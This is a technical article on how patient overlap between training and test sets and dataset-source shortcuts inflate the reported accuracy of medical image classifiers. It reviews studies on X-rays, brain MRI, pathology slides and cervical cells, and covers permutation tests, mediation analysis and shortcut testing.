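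The accuracy is somewhat inflated because Packhäuser and colleagues drew the different-patient pairs at random, so cues such as sex could help tell the two patients apart. Such cues help less in a second test, in which the researchers ranked images by their similarity to a given X-ray. The top-ranked image came from the same patient 99.63% of the time, although it may often have been taken only days earlier or later.

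The network needed a lot of data to perform this well. With 100,000 training pairs instead of 800,000, its AUC was only 0.861. A patient head fitted to a few thousand images could therefore score poorly even if the images contain enough information to identify patients almost perfectly.

Packhäuser and colleagues trained the whole network to recognise people, so their result shows how much the images reveal about identity. Probes on trunks trained for other purposes have identified people less accurately, though still far better than chance. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, trained an encoder to classify four emotions from the EEGs of 15 people, then fitted probes to identify the person. The probes learned from each person's first two recording sessions and were tested on the third.

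A linear probe identified the person correctly 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance, and three other kinds of probe reached between 35% and 43%. With shuffled identities, all four fell to chance. Emotion alone can't explain the score, because with equal amounts of data per person, a head using only which of the four emotions a recording shows would be right at most 4/15 of the time, or 26.7%.

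Because the test data came from a separate session, the probe could not have merely matched neighbouring stretches of one recording. But the encoder had trained on the same 15 people, so the score could reflect either memorised individuals or general traits. The score is also a rough estimate, because the 12,330 test samples come from only 15 sessions and another 15 people might be easier or harder to tell apart.

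In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, probes identified the correct patient for 14.0% of slides with the patch-averaging encoder, CONCH, and 20.3% with the whole-slide encoder, TITAN. These scores are 45 and 65 times chance, which implies about 320 patients. Probes that predicted which institution supplied the tissue had AUCs of 0.955 and 0.980.

Each patient's slides here are sections of tissue from a single case, not from separate visits. They typically share a staining batch and scanner settings, so the probe may have detected the batch rather than the patient.

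The multiples of chance are also less impressive than they sound, because a head that only sorted these patients into 65 equal groups, perhaps by institution and type of cancer, would also score 65 times chance. The study's similarity measurements make this a real possibility. On a scale where 1 means that two feature vectors point in the same direction, TITAN's features had an average similarity of 0.23 for slides from different institutions. The average was 0.51 higher for slides from different patients at the same institution, and 0.67 higher for slides from the same patient. So about three quarters of the extra similarity between a patient's slides is also present between different patients at the same institution. Scoring the patient probe within each institution would show how much it recognises beyond the institution.

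### From a recognised patient to a correct diagnosis

Suppose a network in the constructed example uses no source cues and has learned nothing about disease. Under an image-level split, it recognises 60% of the test patients from their training images and repeats the diagnosis given in their labels. It guesses for the other 40% and gets half of them right. Its clinical accuracy is 60% + 20% = 80%.

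More generally, let r be the share of test patients the network recognises and a its accuracy on patients it doesn't recognise. If recognition is no more common among easy cases than hard ones, then

accuracy = r + (1 − r)a

and the inflation is r(1 − a). The better the network is at diagnosis, the less there is to inflate. With r at 60%, a network that guesses gains 30 points, while a network that is right 90% of the time gains only six. A small gap can therefore hide a lot of recognition.

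Under a patient-disjoint split, r is zero, and the network that scored 80% now scores 50%. Its patient head may be just as accurate as before when fitted and tested on separate images of the same people, but that accuracy is no longer evidence of an inflated clinical score. Readers should check a paper's clinical split before interpreting a high patient-head score.

The patient head's accuracy is also a poor estimate of r, because the clinical head can predict the right diagnosis without identifying the exact patient. Suppose the features narrow each test image down to three equally likely training patients, one of whom is correct. A patient head would be right a third of the time. A clinical head that predicts the majority diagnosis among the three is wrong only if both of the other patients have the opposite diagnosis, which happens a quarter of the time. Its accuracy is therefore 75%,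 compared with the 66.7% that the formula gives for r = 1/3.

The estimated clinical score can also be too high, because the clinical head may not use identity information that the patient head uses, and a patient's diagnosis may change between images. If only 80% of recognised patients still have the diagnosis from their training images, the network in the first example scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%, instead of 80%.

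### Training on both kinds of split

The direct way to measure inflation is to train the same model twice, once on a patient-disjoint split and once on an image-level split. The two splits should have the same number of images and the same mix of diagnoses in each part. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from a larger training set or an easier test set.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, compared patient-disjoint folds with random folds, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients who each had one of three types of brain tumour. They started with five patient-disjoint folds, then randomly reassigned the slices to five new folds, keeping the number of slices of each tumour type in every fold the same. This put 224 of the patients in more than one fold. They trained four common image networks on each set of folds,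 so every slice received one prediction from each network for each set.

All four networks scored higher under the image-level split, by 3.2 to 4.6 points of balanced accuracy. ResNet50 rose from 93.9% to 98.2%. Li and Oluwadare resampled whole patients to get a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 6.7 points for this difference. They also repeated the comparison for two of the networks with new splits and training seeds, and the gap stayed between 3.1 and 4.7 points.

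ResNet50's error rate fell by about four points, from 6.1% to 1.8%, which eliminated 70% of its errors. Its probabilities also looked more trustworthy. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3, an improvement that a hospital could not expect with new patients.

Li and Oluwadare caution that patient identity alone does not explain the gap. Slices from one patient share the tumour, the surrounding anatomy and the scanner settings. A network might classify a slice correctly because it was trained on a neighbouring slice of the same tumour, without learning anything that would identify the patient in another scan. Recognising a familiar tumour or patient is no help with a new patient, so the distinction hardly matters for judging the clinical score, but it does matter for explaining the gap with a patient head.

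Another explanation, more favourable to the image-level split, is that its training folds contain slices from nearly all 233 patients, while the patient-disjoint folds contain about 186. Training on more patients could improve a network's performance on new patients.

Li and Oluwadare ran a second experiment that held the number of slices and the test set constant. They added slices to the training data, either from the test patients or from other patients with the same type of tumour. Slices from the test patients helped more in all four comparisons, by 5.9 and 0.2 points for ResNet50 on two folds and by 4.5 and 1.9 points for DenseNet121. The average is about three points, close to the original gap. But only the largest difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and adding slices from a larger share of the test patients didn't consistently increase the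 benefit.

*When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations more cleanly. It used images of single cervical cells that the makers of public datasets had cropped from larger microscope images. The datasets don't identify patients, so the researchers grouped the crops by microscope field or slide. Their results therefore concern leakage from shared fields or slides, which is closely related to patient leakage, and grouping by patient might reveal more.

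In an experiment on the SIPaKMeD dataset, the test set stayed the same and every training set had 1,100 crops. The training sets differed in whether they included other crops from the test fields and whether they drew on 504 or 720 fields. Including crops from the test fields raised accuracy by 1.73 points (confidence interval 0.95 to 2.51), while using 720 fields instead of 504 changed it by 0.00 points (−0.65 to 0.64). At least in this dataset, the advantage came from having seen the test fields and not from more varied training data.

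| Data | Group kept on one side of the split | Networks | Score with groups separate | Score with groups mixed | Share of errors that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | patient | ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 70% |
| Brain MRI | patient | DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 58% |
| Cervical cells, SIPaKMeD | microscope field | average of 12 | 96.2% | 97.1% | 25% |
| Cervical cells, CRIC | slide | average of 6 | 78.4% | 90.5% | 56% |

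The scores are balanced accuracy for the brain scans and ordinary accuracy for the cells.

CRIC's 12-point gap is hard to explain by networks simply recognizing the slide. Every SIPaKMeD field contains one type of cell, so identifying the field is enough to determine the cell type. CRIC slides contain several types. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether networks that had seen a slide tended to assign its most common type to the rarer cells, and found the opposite effect. They didn't repeat the controlled experiment on CRIC, so part of its gap could have another cause.

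Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a probe's score predicts the size of the inflation. Linear probes identified the SIPaKMeD field from the features 25.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a head that knew only the cell type. When the researchers erased most of this information, the probe's accuracy fell to 5.4%, but the gap between the two splits stayed at 0.93 to 0.95 points after they refitted the clinical head. Information that a linear probe couldn't detect may have sustained the gap.

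The advantage from seen fields fell from 1.72 points to 0.46 when the researchers gave each test cell the colour statistics of an unseen field with the same type of cell. Removing the background or evening out the lighting had no such effect. This suggests the networks relied on something about a field's appearance. The colour change can't serve as a fix in practice, because it used the correct label to choose the new field.

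Patient overlap can inflate scores even when the trunk hasn't trained on the patients. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, fitted two standard classifiers to frozen features of blood cells from 73 people, some of whom had leukaemia. The features came from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The classifiers' AUCs were 0.920 and 0.916 when the same people were in the training and test data, and 0.880 and 0.878 when the people were different.

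Albzour expects a larger gap for networks trained end to end, but did not test this. The two classifiers' AUCs fell much further on a separate test set of 28 new people, to 0.744 and 0.781, than they did when the split changed, so patient overlap wasn't the only problem.

### Auditing a benchmark that already exists

Retraining under two splits requires patient identifiers. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* describes how to recover some of them for the Nickparvar collection, a popular set of brain MRIs combined from three sources. One of these sources, the release that Li and Oluwadare used, records the patient for every slice.

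The researchers shrank each image to 64 × 64 grey pixels, rescaled the pixel values to remove differences in overall brightness and contrast, and computed the image's correlation with every slice in the original release. They counted a correlation of at least 0.98 as a match and assigned the image the patient identifier of the matching slice. As a check, they ran the same comparison on the images without tumours, which came from another source, and found no matches.

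Of the 1,600 test images, 201 could be traced to a patient, and 192 of those (95.5%) had another slice from the same patient in the official training set. This rate may not hold for the whole test set, because the other images may come from sources where patients contributed fewer slices. In a second collection, SARTAJ, all 28 traceable test images shared a patient with the training set.

The researchers also found that 460 of the Nickparvar test images were nearly identical to images in the training set. They trained nine networks on the official training set and tested them with and without these 460 images. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.9 points higher without them, and the best network scored 95.0% both times.

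This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Oluwadare, because the two studies measured different things. Removing duplicates from the test set leaves other images of patients who also appear in the training set, so patient overlap can inflate the score both before and after removal. The duplicates could also have been harder than the other test images, which would hide any benefit from training on them.

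To test this second possibility, the researchers used two general models that had not trained on these collections. One scored 3.5 points higher on the duplicates and the other scored 10.1 points lower, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the comparison.

A patient-disjoint split wouldn't repair this benchmark. The images without tumours come from a different source than most of the images with tumours. A classifier that read only file headers could separate the two groups with 95.9% balanced accuracy. The best network reached 98.9%. The networks can't read the headers, but the images may contain other traces of the same sources.

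*Auditing Data Leakage* compared the accuracy of WSI-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pathology slides, on patients who were in its training data and on new patients. The training data included 92.3% of the patients in one of the model's test benchmarks. Depending on the subset, the model was 3.4 to 7.5 points more accurate on the shared patients than on the new ones.

The evidence for inflation here is weaker than the researchers suggest. In the largest subset, which pools uterine and colon cancer, the model was right on 65.9% of 325 items from shared patients and 62.1% of 58 items from new ones. That 3.8-point difference has a standard error of about seven points, even if every item is independent. The four subsets also overlap, although the researchers describe them as independent. Uterine cancer is part of the pool, and the two subsets defined by type of question contain 14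 and 44 items from new patients, which add up to the pool's 58.

The paper doesn't report results for colon cancer alone, but subtracting the uterine cancer counts from the pool gives them. The model was right on 86 of 135 colon cancer items from shared patients (63.7%) and 14 of 22 from new ones (63.6%). The whole difference in the pool therefore comes from uterine cancer.

The researchers confirmed the overlap by matching exact patient identifiers. In one benchmark's own split, 83.1% of the test patients also appeared in the training set. Another benchmark's split had no patient overlap, but every institution in its test set also appeared in its training set, so a model could still use the source shortcut.

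### The dispute over record-wise splitting

Researchers who work with phones and wearable sensors usually call an image-level split record-wise and a patient-disjoint split subject-wise. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued that a test should resemble how doctors will use the model, so a model that will diagnose new people needs a subject-wise test.

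They illustrate the problem with the walking speeds of four people. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor predictor of the disease here, and a subject-wise test gives an accuracy of about 50%. But if each person contributes ten records and nine of those are in the training set, the classifier can learn that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and its record-wise accuracy is 100%.

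Saeb and colleagues then compared the two splits on phone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. The record-wise error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. The subject-wise error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with 30. Each person did all six activities, so identifying the person doesn't reveal the activity. The classifier probably benefited from training on other recordings of the same person walking or sitting. Patient overlap can therefore inflate a score even when identity and label are unrelated.

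The true error on new people is unknown in real data, so they also simulated data. Each simulated feature combined an effect of the disease, a fixed trait specific to the person and variation between that person's records. They trained classifiers under both splits, then measured the true error on ten newly simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to it, and the record-wise estimate was far too low. The difference shrank as the number of people grew from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to identify, but it did not disappear.

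M. A. Little, who had reviewed the paper, replied in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. He agreed that the problem was important but argued that subject-wise cross-validation does not fix it.

Little's objection is right about training. In a dataset where identity and diagnosis go together, a network can learn to recognise its training patients however the developer splits the data. The network in the constructed example is useless under either split, though it scores 80% under one and 50% under the other. A subject-wise split exposes this failure but doesn't prevent it, and improving the model requires more patients or a different training method. The 80% is still a poor estimate of how the network would do with new patients.

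Saeb and colleagues allow the same patients in both the training and test sets only when the model will be used to follow patients it was trained on. The developer can then train on those patients' earlier records and test on their later ones, and the model can legitimately use patient identity. A random record-wise split is still wrong here, because it lets the model train on records from after the one it has to predict.

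*Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, a later tutorial on health records, also warns of the added risk in record-wise splitting.

### A permutation test for identity confounding

Part of the dispute was about whether recognition really explains the high record-wise scores. Saeb and colleagues had shown that it could in simulations, whose results depend on how strong one makes the disease and the personal peculiarities. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore designed their control run with shuffled diagnoses, which works on the actual data. As a formal test, it has four steps:

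1. Train the classifier under a record-wise split with the real diagnoses, and note its AUC.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses person by person, train again and note the new AUC.
3. Repeat step 2 many times. Chaibub Neto and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions.
4. Count the share of shuffled AUCs that are at least as high as the real one. This is the p-value for whether the classifier has learned anything about the disease beyond recognising people.

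Their illustration has eight people with two records each. Persons 1 to 4 are patients and persons 5 to 8 are healthy. In one shuffle, persons 2 and 3 become "healthy", persons 5 and 8 become "patients", and the rest keep their labels. One record of each person goes into the training set and the other into the test set. The shuffled labels no longer follow the disease, but person 2 is "healthy" in both sets, so a classifier that recognises person 2 can still predict the shuffled label of the test record correctly.

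With only eight people, the test has little power. There are 70 ways to label four of them as patients, and one of these is the real labelling, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.014. With 11 patients and 11 healthy people, as in their smallest Parkinson's datasets, there are 705,432 ways.

When they ran the test on larger groups of people, the shuffled AUCs moved closer to 0.5. For voice recordings, the groups contained 22, 42 and 240 people. They attribute the change to the difficulty of identifying one person among many. But the minimum number of records per person also fell, from 100 in the smallest group to 10 in the largest, so the classifier had less material from which to learn each voice.

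The difference between the real and shuffled scores can understate how far above chance the model would score on new patients. Suppose a network in the constructed example recognises 60% of test patients and has also learned enough about the disease to be right on 70% of the others. Its real accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%. With shuffled diagnoses it is 80%, because the network can no longer learn the disease and has to guess for patients it doesn't recognise. The difference is eight points, but under a patient-disjoint split the network would score 70%, which is 20 points above chance.

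If the network recognised every test patient, it would score 100% with both real and shuffled diagnoses. Comparing the two scores would give no sign that it had learned the disease, even if it could correctly diagnose 70% of new patients. A score with real diagnoses that falls in the middle of the scores with shuffled diagnoses is good evidence that recognition alone could produce the reported score, but only a patient-disjoint split can show what else the network has learned.

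The test in this form also requires each person to have a single diagnosis, so it doesn't apply directly to chest X-rays of patients who recover from pneumonia, or to a disease whose severity changes between visits. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that restricted shuffling might work in such cases, but leave that for future research.

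## Testing whether the clinical prediction uses what the heads read

A clinical head can ignore much of what its features contain, so Glocker and colleagues compare a probe to a diagnostic test with "100% sensitivity but unknown specificity". A low score is evidence that the head doesn't use the attribute, provided the probe had enough data, but a high score doesn't show that it does. In their chest X-ray experiments, a probe on the disease network separated Black patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC was also 0.78 on a network trained only on ordinary photographs, which can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, and 0.67 on one with random weights.

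Testing for use therefore requires something beyond the probe. The table lists the options roughly in order of cost.

| Test | What it needs | Sign that the model uses the source |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring within each dataset | the model's predictions | The pooled AUC is well above the AUC within datasets. |
| Equalising prevalence | the same predictions, resampled | The pooled AUC falls. |
| Mediation analysis | the predictions and a probe | Predictions vary with the source among patients with the same diagnosis. |
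| Subtracting the source from the features | saved features and a new clinical head | The AUC within datasets falls. |
| Shortcut testing | dozens of retrained networks | Gaps between sites grow as the features encode more about the source. |
| Testing at new sites | data from other hospitals | The clinical score falls. |

### Scoring each dataset separately

In the constructed example, the model that uses only the source has a pooled AUC of about 0.86 but an AUC of 0.5 within each dataset. Real models are more likely to combine source information with real signs of disease. Suppose the images contain evidence of disease that by itself gives an AUC of 0.80 in all three datasets. The calculation assumes that this evidence is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in sick and healthy patients. One model uses only this evidence. Another also adjusts each score for the disease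 prevalence in the dataset, using Bayes' rule.

| What the model uses | AUC within each dataset | Pooled AUC | Pooled AUC at equal prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Disease only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Disease and source | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Adding the same amount to every score in a dataset doesn't change the ranking within it, so the two models that detect disease have the same AUC within each dataset and differ only in their pooled AUC. A good AUC within datasets shows that a model has learned something besides the recorded source, but the model may still use the source as well.

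The difference matters when doctors apply a threshold. If both models predict disease whenever they estimate its probability at above 50%, the model that uses only disease evidence detects 72% of sick patients in every dataset. The model that also uses the source detects 11% of sick patients in A and 99% in C. A paper on a multi-source model should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each dataset at a shared threshold, as well as the AUC.

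Pooled AUC can exceed within-dataset AUC even when the model uses no shortcut. If the hospital with more pneumonia also sees more severe cases, as may have happened in the study by Zech and colleagues, a model that detects only pneumonia will do better on the pooled data. The comparison can also miss a shortcut when one dataset label covers several sources, such as the two parts of CMMD. It doesn't test for patient leakage, because recognising patients raises the AUC within datasets too.

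### Equalising prevalence in the test set

A developer can also resample the test set so that the source no longer predicts the diagnosis. In the constructed example, this means drawing 2,000 sick and 2,000 healthy images from each dataset, with replacement. The performance of the model that uses both disease and source then falls from 0.92 to 0.67 (last column of the table), below that of the model that uses disease alone, because it still lowers every score in A and raises every score in C.

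To study race, Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets to include equal numbers of images from White, Asian and Black patients, with the groups matched on age and disease prevalence. Before resampling, their CheXpert network wrongly predicted "no finding" for 23% of Black patients' images that had findings, compared with 20% for White patients. After resampling, the rate was 20% for both groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate went from 25% to 21% for Black patients and from 19% to 20% for White patients.

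For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, a difference remained after resampling, with the CheXpert network detecting 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients. The gap can't come from differences in recorded age or prevalence, but it could come from errors in the labels as well as from the network.

Matching on age is a more likely explanation than equal prevalence for why the gap for "no finding" closed, because the Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average. Equal prevalence alone probably didn't close it, since sampling at random from the sick and from the healthy leaves a group's expected error rates unchanged. Resampling to compare hospitals should therefore match on age and other recorded differences as well as prevalence.

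Another check from the same study takes little work if a second model is available. Glocker and colleagues ran the network trained on MIMIC-CXR on the CheXpert test set, and its error rate for Black patients was again 23%. Because the two training sets differ a lot in their patients and diagnoses, the researchers suspected that the composition of the test set explained the result. Similarly, if a model trained elsewhere shows the same gap between hospitals A and C, the gap probably comes from their patients or images rather than from a link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data.

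Resampling doesn't add new patients, though. Dataset A contains only 400 images with the disease, from 100 patients, so drawing 2,000 images uses each one five times on average. The confidence interval has to be based on the 100 patients.

### Mediation analysis

Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, asked whether a disease classifier was actually classifying scans by site. Their network distinguished people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people with 74% accuracy on brain scans from 41 sites. They froze the network and replaced its last layer with new linear heads trained to predict site, scanner model and sex.

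| Head | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 2 | 74% |
| Site | 41 | 71% |
| Scanner model | 19 | 79% |
| Sex | 2 | 75% |

These accuracies aren't comparable with each other, because always answering "male" would be right for 65% of the test scans, while guessing among 41 equally likely sites would be right for 2.4%. An overlapping team had trained a network directly to identify the site, also on 1,880 scans from 41 sites, and it reached 85%. Compared with that, the site accuracy here shows that training for Parkinson's disease left much of the site information in the features. All four accuracies may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the test loss to decide when to stop training.

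They then used mediation analysis, which divides the association between two variables into a part that runs through a third variable (the indirect effect) and a part that doesn't (the direct effect). The first two variables were a person's true diagnosis and the network's diagnosis. The third was the site predicted by the probe, converted into a variable for how often Parkinson's disease occurred there. They repeated the analysis for the scanner but not for sex, because the disease was about equally common in both sexes.

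For site, the indirect effect was 1.499 and the direct effect was 1.490. For the scanner, they were 0.728 and 2.003. By these figures, about half of the association between true and predicted diagnosis ran through the site and about a quarter through the scanner. Some of the effects exceed 1, so they can't be differences in probability and are presumably on the log-odds scale. Direct and indirect effects don't simply add up to a total on that scale, so these shares are only rough. Souza and colleagues stress that the indirect effect for site is larger than the direct effect, but the difference is 0.009 and both standard errors exceed 0.2.

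A more basic problem is that the probe and the clinical head take the same features as input. Suppose that, in the constructed example, a model's features contain only evidence of disease. The best dataset probe then predicts "C" when disease is more likely than not and "A" otherwise, so its prediction matches the model's diagnosis for every image. A mediation analysis would attribute the whole association to the source, although the model has no information about the source beyond the diagnosis.

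The site probe of Souza and colleagues detected more than the diagnosis, since a head given only a yes-or-no diagnosis can predict at most two sites. But the errors of the diagnosis and site heads can still be correlated. If a healthy person's features resemble those of Parkinson's patients, the diagnosis head may wrongly predict Parkinson's and the site head may predict a site with many Parkinson's patients.

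Using the recorded site instead of the probe's output avoids this problem. The test is then whether predictions differ between sites among people with the same true diagnosis. But the sites in this study recruited different groups of people. One large project mainly enrolled newly diagnosed patients, and another covered the whole course of the disease short of dementia. A network that detects only real signs of Parkinson's disease would miss more of the early cases, so its predictions would still vary with the site. One collection had only healthy people, so it has no patients on whom to measure sensitivity.

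Mediation on observed data can therefore show that predictions vary with the site in a way the recorded diagnosis doesn't explain, which is a good reason to run a stronger test. But establishing that the network would change its diagnosis if the same brain had been scanned elsewhere requires an intervention, such as changing the features, the training, or the cue in the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the X-ray markers.

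### Subtracting the source and refitting the clinical head

Changing the features takes the least work of these interventions because it leaves the trunk unchanged. Kim and colleagues subtracted 24 patient attributes, including sex and heart failure, from the features one at a time and measured the drop in clinical AUC for ten chest findings and six encoders.

How well a probe could read an attribute was a poor predictor of the size of the drop. Race had an average probe AUC of 0.83, but removing it lowered the clinical AUC by only 0.0015. The odds ratio between the attribute and the finding, which measures how strongly they are associated in the data, was a much better predictor. Its logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in the drops. By this measure, the sources to worry about are those with very different disease prevalence. In the constructed example, the odds of disease are 81 times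 higher in C than in A.

But this test is also most likely to raise a false alarm when associations are strong. The disease-only model in the table above has an AUC of 0.80. Its evidence of disease is higher on average in C than in A because more people in C are sick. Subtracting each dataset's average removes that difference, and the pooled AUC falls to 0.68, even though the model never used the source. The AUC within each dataset is still 0.80, so the developer should measure any drop there.

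The same thing may have happened with heart failure, which showed the largest drop in the study. Heart failure causes some of the findings that the classifier had to detect, so subtracting everything that varies with it probably also removes some signs of those findings. For this reason, Kim and colleagues call their measure associational and say it doesn't establish that the classifier relies on the attribute rather than on related features of the image.

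They also found that a performance gap between groups is poor evidence that a model uses group identity in its predictions. The average AUC gap between racial groups was 0.071 before they subtracted race from the features and 0.070 afterwards. A model can perform worse at one hospital without identifying the hospital, because the disease is harder to see there.

### Shortcut testing

Retraining the trunk takes more compute, but it lets the developer change how much the features encode and measure the effect on the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues compared a network trained only on disease with one trained jointly on disease, sex and race. Joint training made race and sex easier to read from the features. A probe for race on the disease-only network had an AUC about 0.17 lower than the joint network's race head, and for sex the difference was 0.07. With joint training, the AUCs for "no finding"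 and effusion fell by only 0.01 on CheXpert and didn't change on MIMIC-CXR. This suggests that race and sex add little to these diagnoses, although an overall AUC can hide changes within groups.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, turned this comparison into a sweep. They focused on age, which is a harder case than race because age affects the risk of many diseases, so a network that uses it may be making a better diagnosis. They therefore defined a shortcut more narrowly than usual, as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

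Their main experiment used the NIH chest X-rays, with effusion as the diagnosis:

1. Train a clinical head and an age head on a shared trunk, using 25 different gradient scalings, both positive and negative. Repeat each with five seeds, for 125 networks.
2. Freeze every trunk and fit a fresh linear probe for age. Its average error in years measures how much the features encode about age.
3. Measure how much each network's mistakes depend on the patient's age.
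4. Set aside networks with a clinical AUC below 0.8, and compute the rank correlation between the age error and the unfairness of the rest.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network directly to predict age, and its predictions were off by 6.4 years on average. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years. The probe on an ordinary effusion network was off by 11.9 years, so those features contained only a little information about age. The sweep covered most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.

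For step 3 they used a measure called separation. They fitted one logistic regression that predicts the network's yes-or-no answer from age among patients with effusion, and another among patients without it. Separation is the average size of the two age coefficients:

separation = (|β with effusion| + |β without effusion|) / 2

The age coefficient is zero if age makes no systematic difference to the network's mistakes. A coefficient of 0.01 per year means the odds of a positive answer increase by e^(0.01 × 10) − 1, or 10.5%, over a decade. Brown and colleagues describe this as a change in performance, though strictly it is a change in odds.

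To check that the method detects shortcuts, they also made two altered training sets by leaving out some patients. In one, patients with effusion were 11.2 years older on average than those without. In the other, the two groups had similar ages.

| Diagnosis and attribute | Age difference between patients with and without the diagnosis | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
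| Effusion and age, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |
| Enlarged heart and race | – | 0.469 | < 0.001 |

In the age rows, a negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because a larger age error means the features encode less about age. For race, the researchers measured encoding by the probe's AUC and unfairness by differences in error rates between Black and White patients, so a positive correlation indicates a shortcut.

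The altered data also provide some of the clearest evidence that a network need not use the information a probe can recover from its features. Brown and colleagues selected networks trained on balanced data and networks trained on biased data that encoded age equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, so a probe for age could not have distinguished the two groups. The average separation was 0.0016 (1.6% per decade) for networks trained on balanced data and 0.0384 (47% per decade) for those trained on biased data.

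Choosing networks by an ordinary test score would have meant choosing the biased ones. Their average AUC was 0.901, compared with 0.882 for networks trained on the original data, because age helped to predict effusion in a test set with the same bias. Suppressing age with gradient reversal roughly halved the separation in the biased networks and slightly lowered their AUC.

The acne result comes from a separate network for skin conditions. The network was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, and its features encoded age strongly, but the rank correlation of −0.177 wasn't statistically significant. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut doesn't appear to be the main cause of the lower sensitivity. However, with about 100 networks, a rank correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so −0.177 is statistically indistinguishable from the −0.224 that they took as evidence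 of a shortcut for effusion. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut for acne.

The researchers list other limits. The correlation indicates whether a shortcut is present in the training set-up but not how much harm it does. It is unreliable if the sweep changes the encoding only slightly, or if random seeds change the encoding more than the gradient scaling does. It also depends on a fairness measure that may be noisy when some groups are small. Training more networks lowers the p-value without adding patients, so a small p-value doesn't show whether the result would hold in another group of patients.

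The AUC cut-off in step 4 also matters because a network that gives everyone the same answer has a separation of zero. Strong gradient reversal can therefore make a network look fair by making its clinical predictions useless.

### Adapting the sweep to sources and patients

To test for a source shortcut, the developer replaces the age probe with a fresh dataset probe, scored within each diagnosis, and measures fairness as a gap between sites. This could be the difference between the highest and lowest sensitivity at a shared threshold, with a similar gap for specificity. In the constructed example, the sensitivity gap is zero for the model that uses only disease evidence and 88 points for the one that also uses the source. If the gap shrinks as the dataset probe's score falls, while the AUC within datasets stays about as high, the model was probably using the source.

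The gap is noisy when a site has few sick patients. If 20% of the patients are in the test set, dataset A contributes about 20 patients with the disease, so a sensitivity of 72% has a standard error of about ten percentage points. The highest of several noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if the true sensitivities are equal, so a nonzero gap isn't informative by itself. The important result is how the gap changes over the sweep, with every network tested on the same patients.

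A smaller sweep takes less compute but is much less sensitive. Seven scalings with three seeds each give 21 networks, so the rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.24. Such a sweep could detect a relationship as strong as the one in Brown and colleagues' biased data, but would usually miss one as weak as that in their original data.

The test is harder to adapt to patient identity because there are no groups to compare. If every patient has a single diagnosis, a sick patient contributes only to sensitivity and a healthy one only to specificity, and neither has enough images for a useful estimate. Identity also can't inflate the score for patients who are new to the network, so a patient-disjoint test set alone wouldn't show whether the clinical prediction uses it.

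The natural replacement is the difference between the clinical score on new images of training patients and the score on new patients. In the constructed example, the developer can measure this difference without doubling the number of training runs. The developer trains each network on images 1 to 3 of 2,000 patients, then tests it on image 4 of those patients and on the 1,000 new patients. To measure how much the features encode about identity, the developer fits a patient probe to the training patients' first three images and tests it on the fourth.

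Networks usually do better on familiar patients for reasons other than identity, such as having seen the same tumour before, and the gradient scaling may affect those too. A more serious problem is that when each patient has only one diagnosis, reversing the patient head's gradient also removes information about the disease. The gap between familiar and new patients may then shrink because the network has become worse on familiar patients without improving on new ones. A smaller gap is encouraging only if the score on new patients stays the same or rises.

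### Reading a flat sweep: the kidney stains

Daouk and colleagues adapted shortcut testing to kidney biopsies from people with lupus. Laboratories treat the tissue with one of four stains, which colour it differently, and the researchers wanted to know whether networks use the stain to decide whether a lesion is proliferative (marked by an excess of cells). Their dataset contained 9,674 image patches from 365 slides and three hospitals. A network trained only to identify the stain did so almost perfectly.

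They then trained networks with a lesion head and a stain head, and varied the weight of the stain loss from positive to negative. Accuracy, AUC and the other lesion scores did not change significantly. They conclude that the networks did not measurably use stain as a shortcut to predict lesions, and suggest that the variety of stains and hospitals in the data makes such a shortcut less likely.

That conclusion may well be right, but the sweep is weak evidence for it. A flat result is informative only if the amount of stain information in the features changed, and the paper doesn't report training a new probe on the features to check whether it did. The stain head's own scores can't show this, because the head was untrained at zero weight and trained to be wrong at negative weights. Perhaps every network in the sweep encoded the stain about equally well, in which case we wouldn't expect the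 lesion scores to change.

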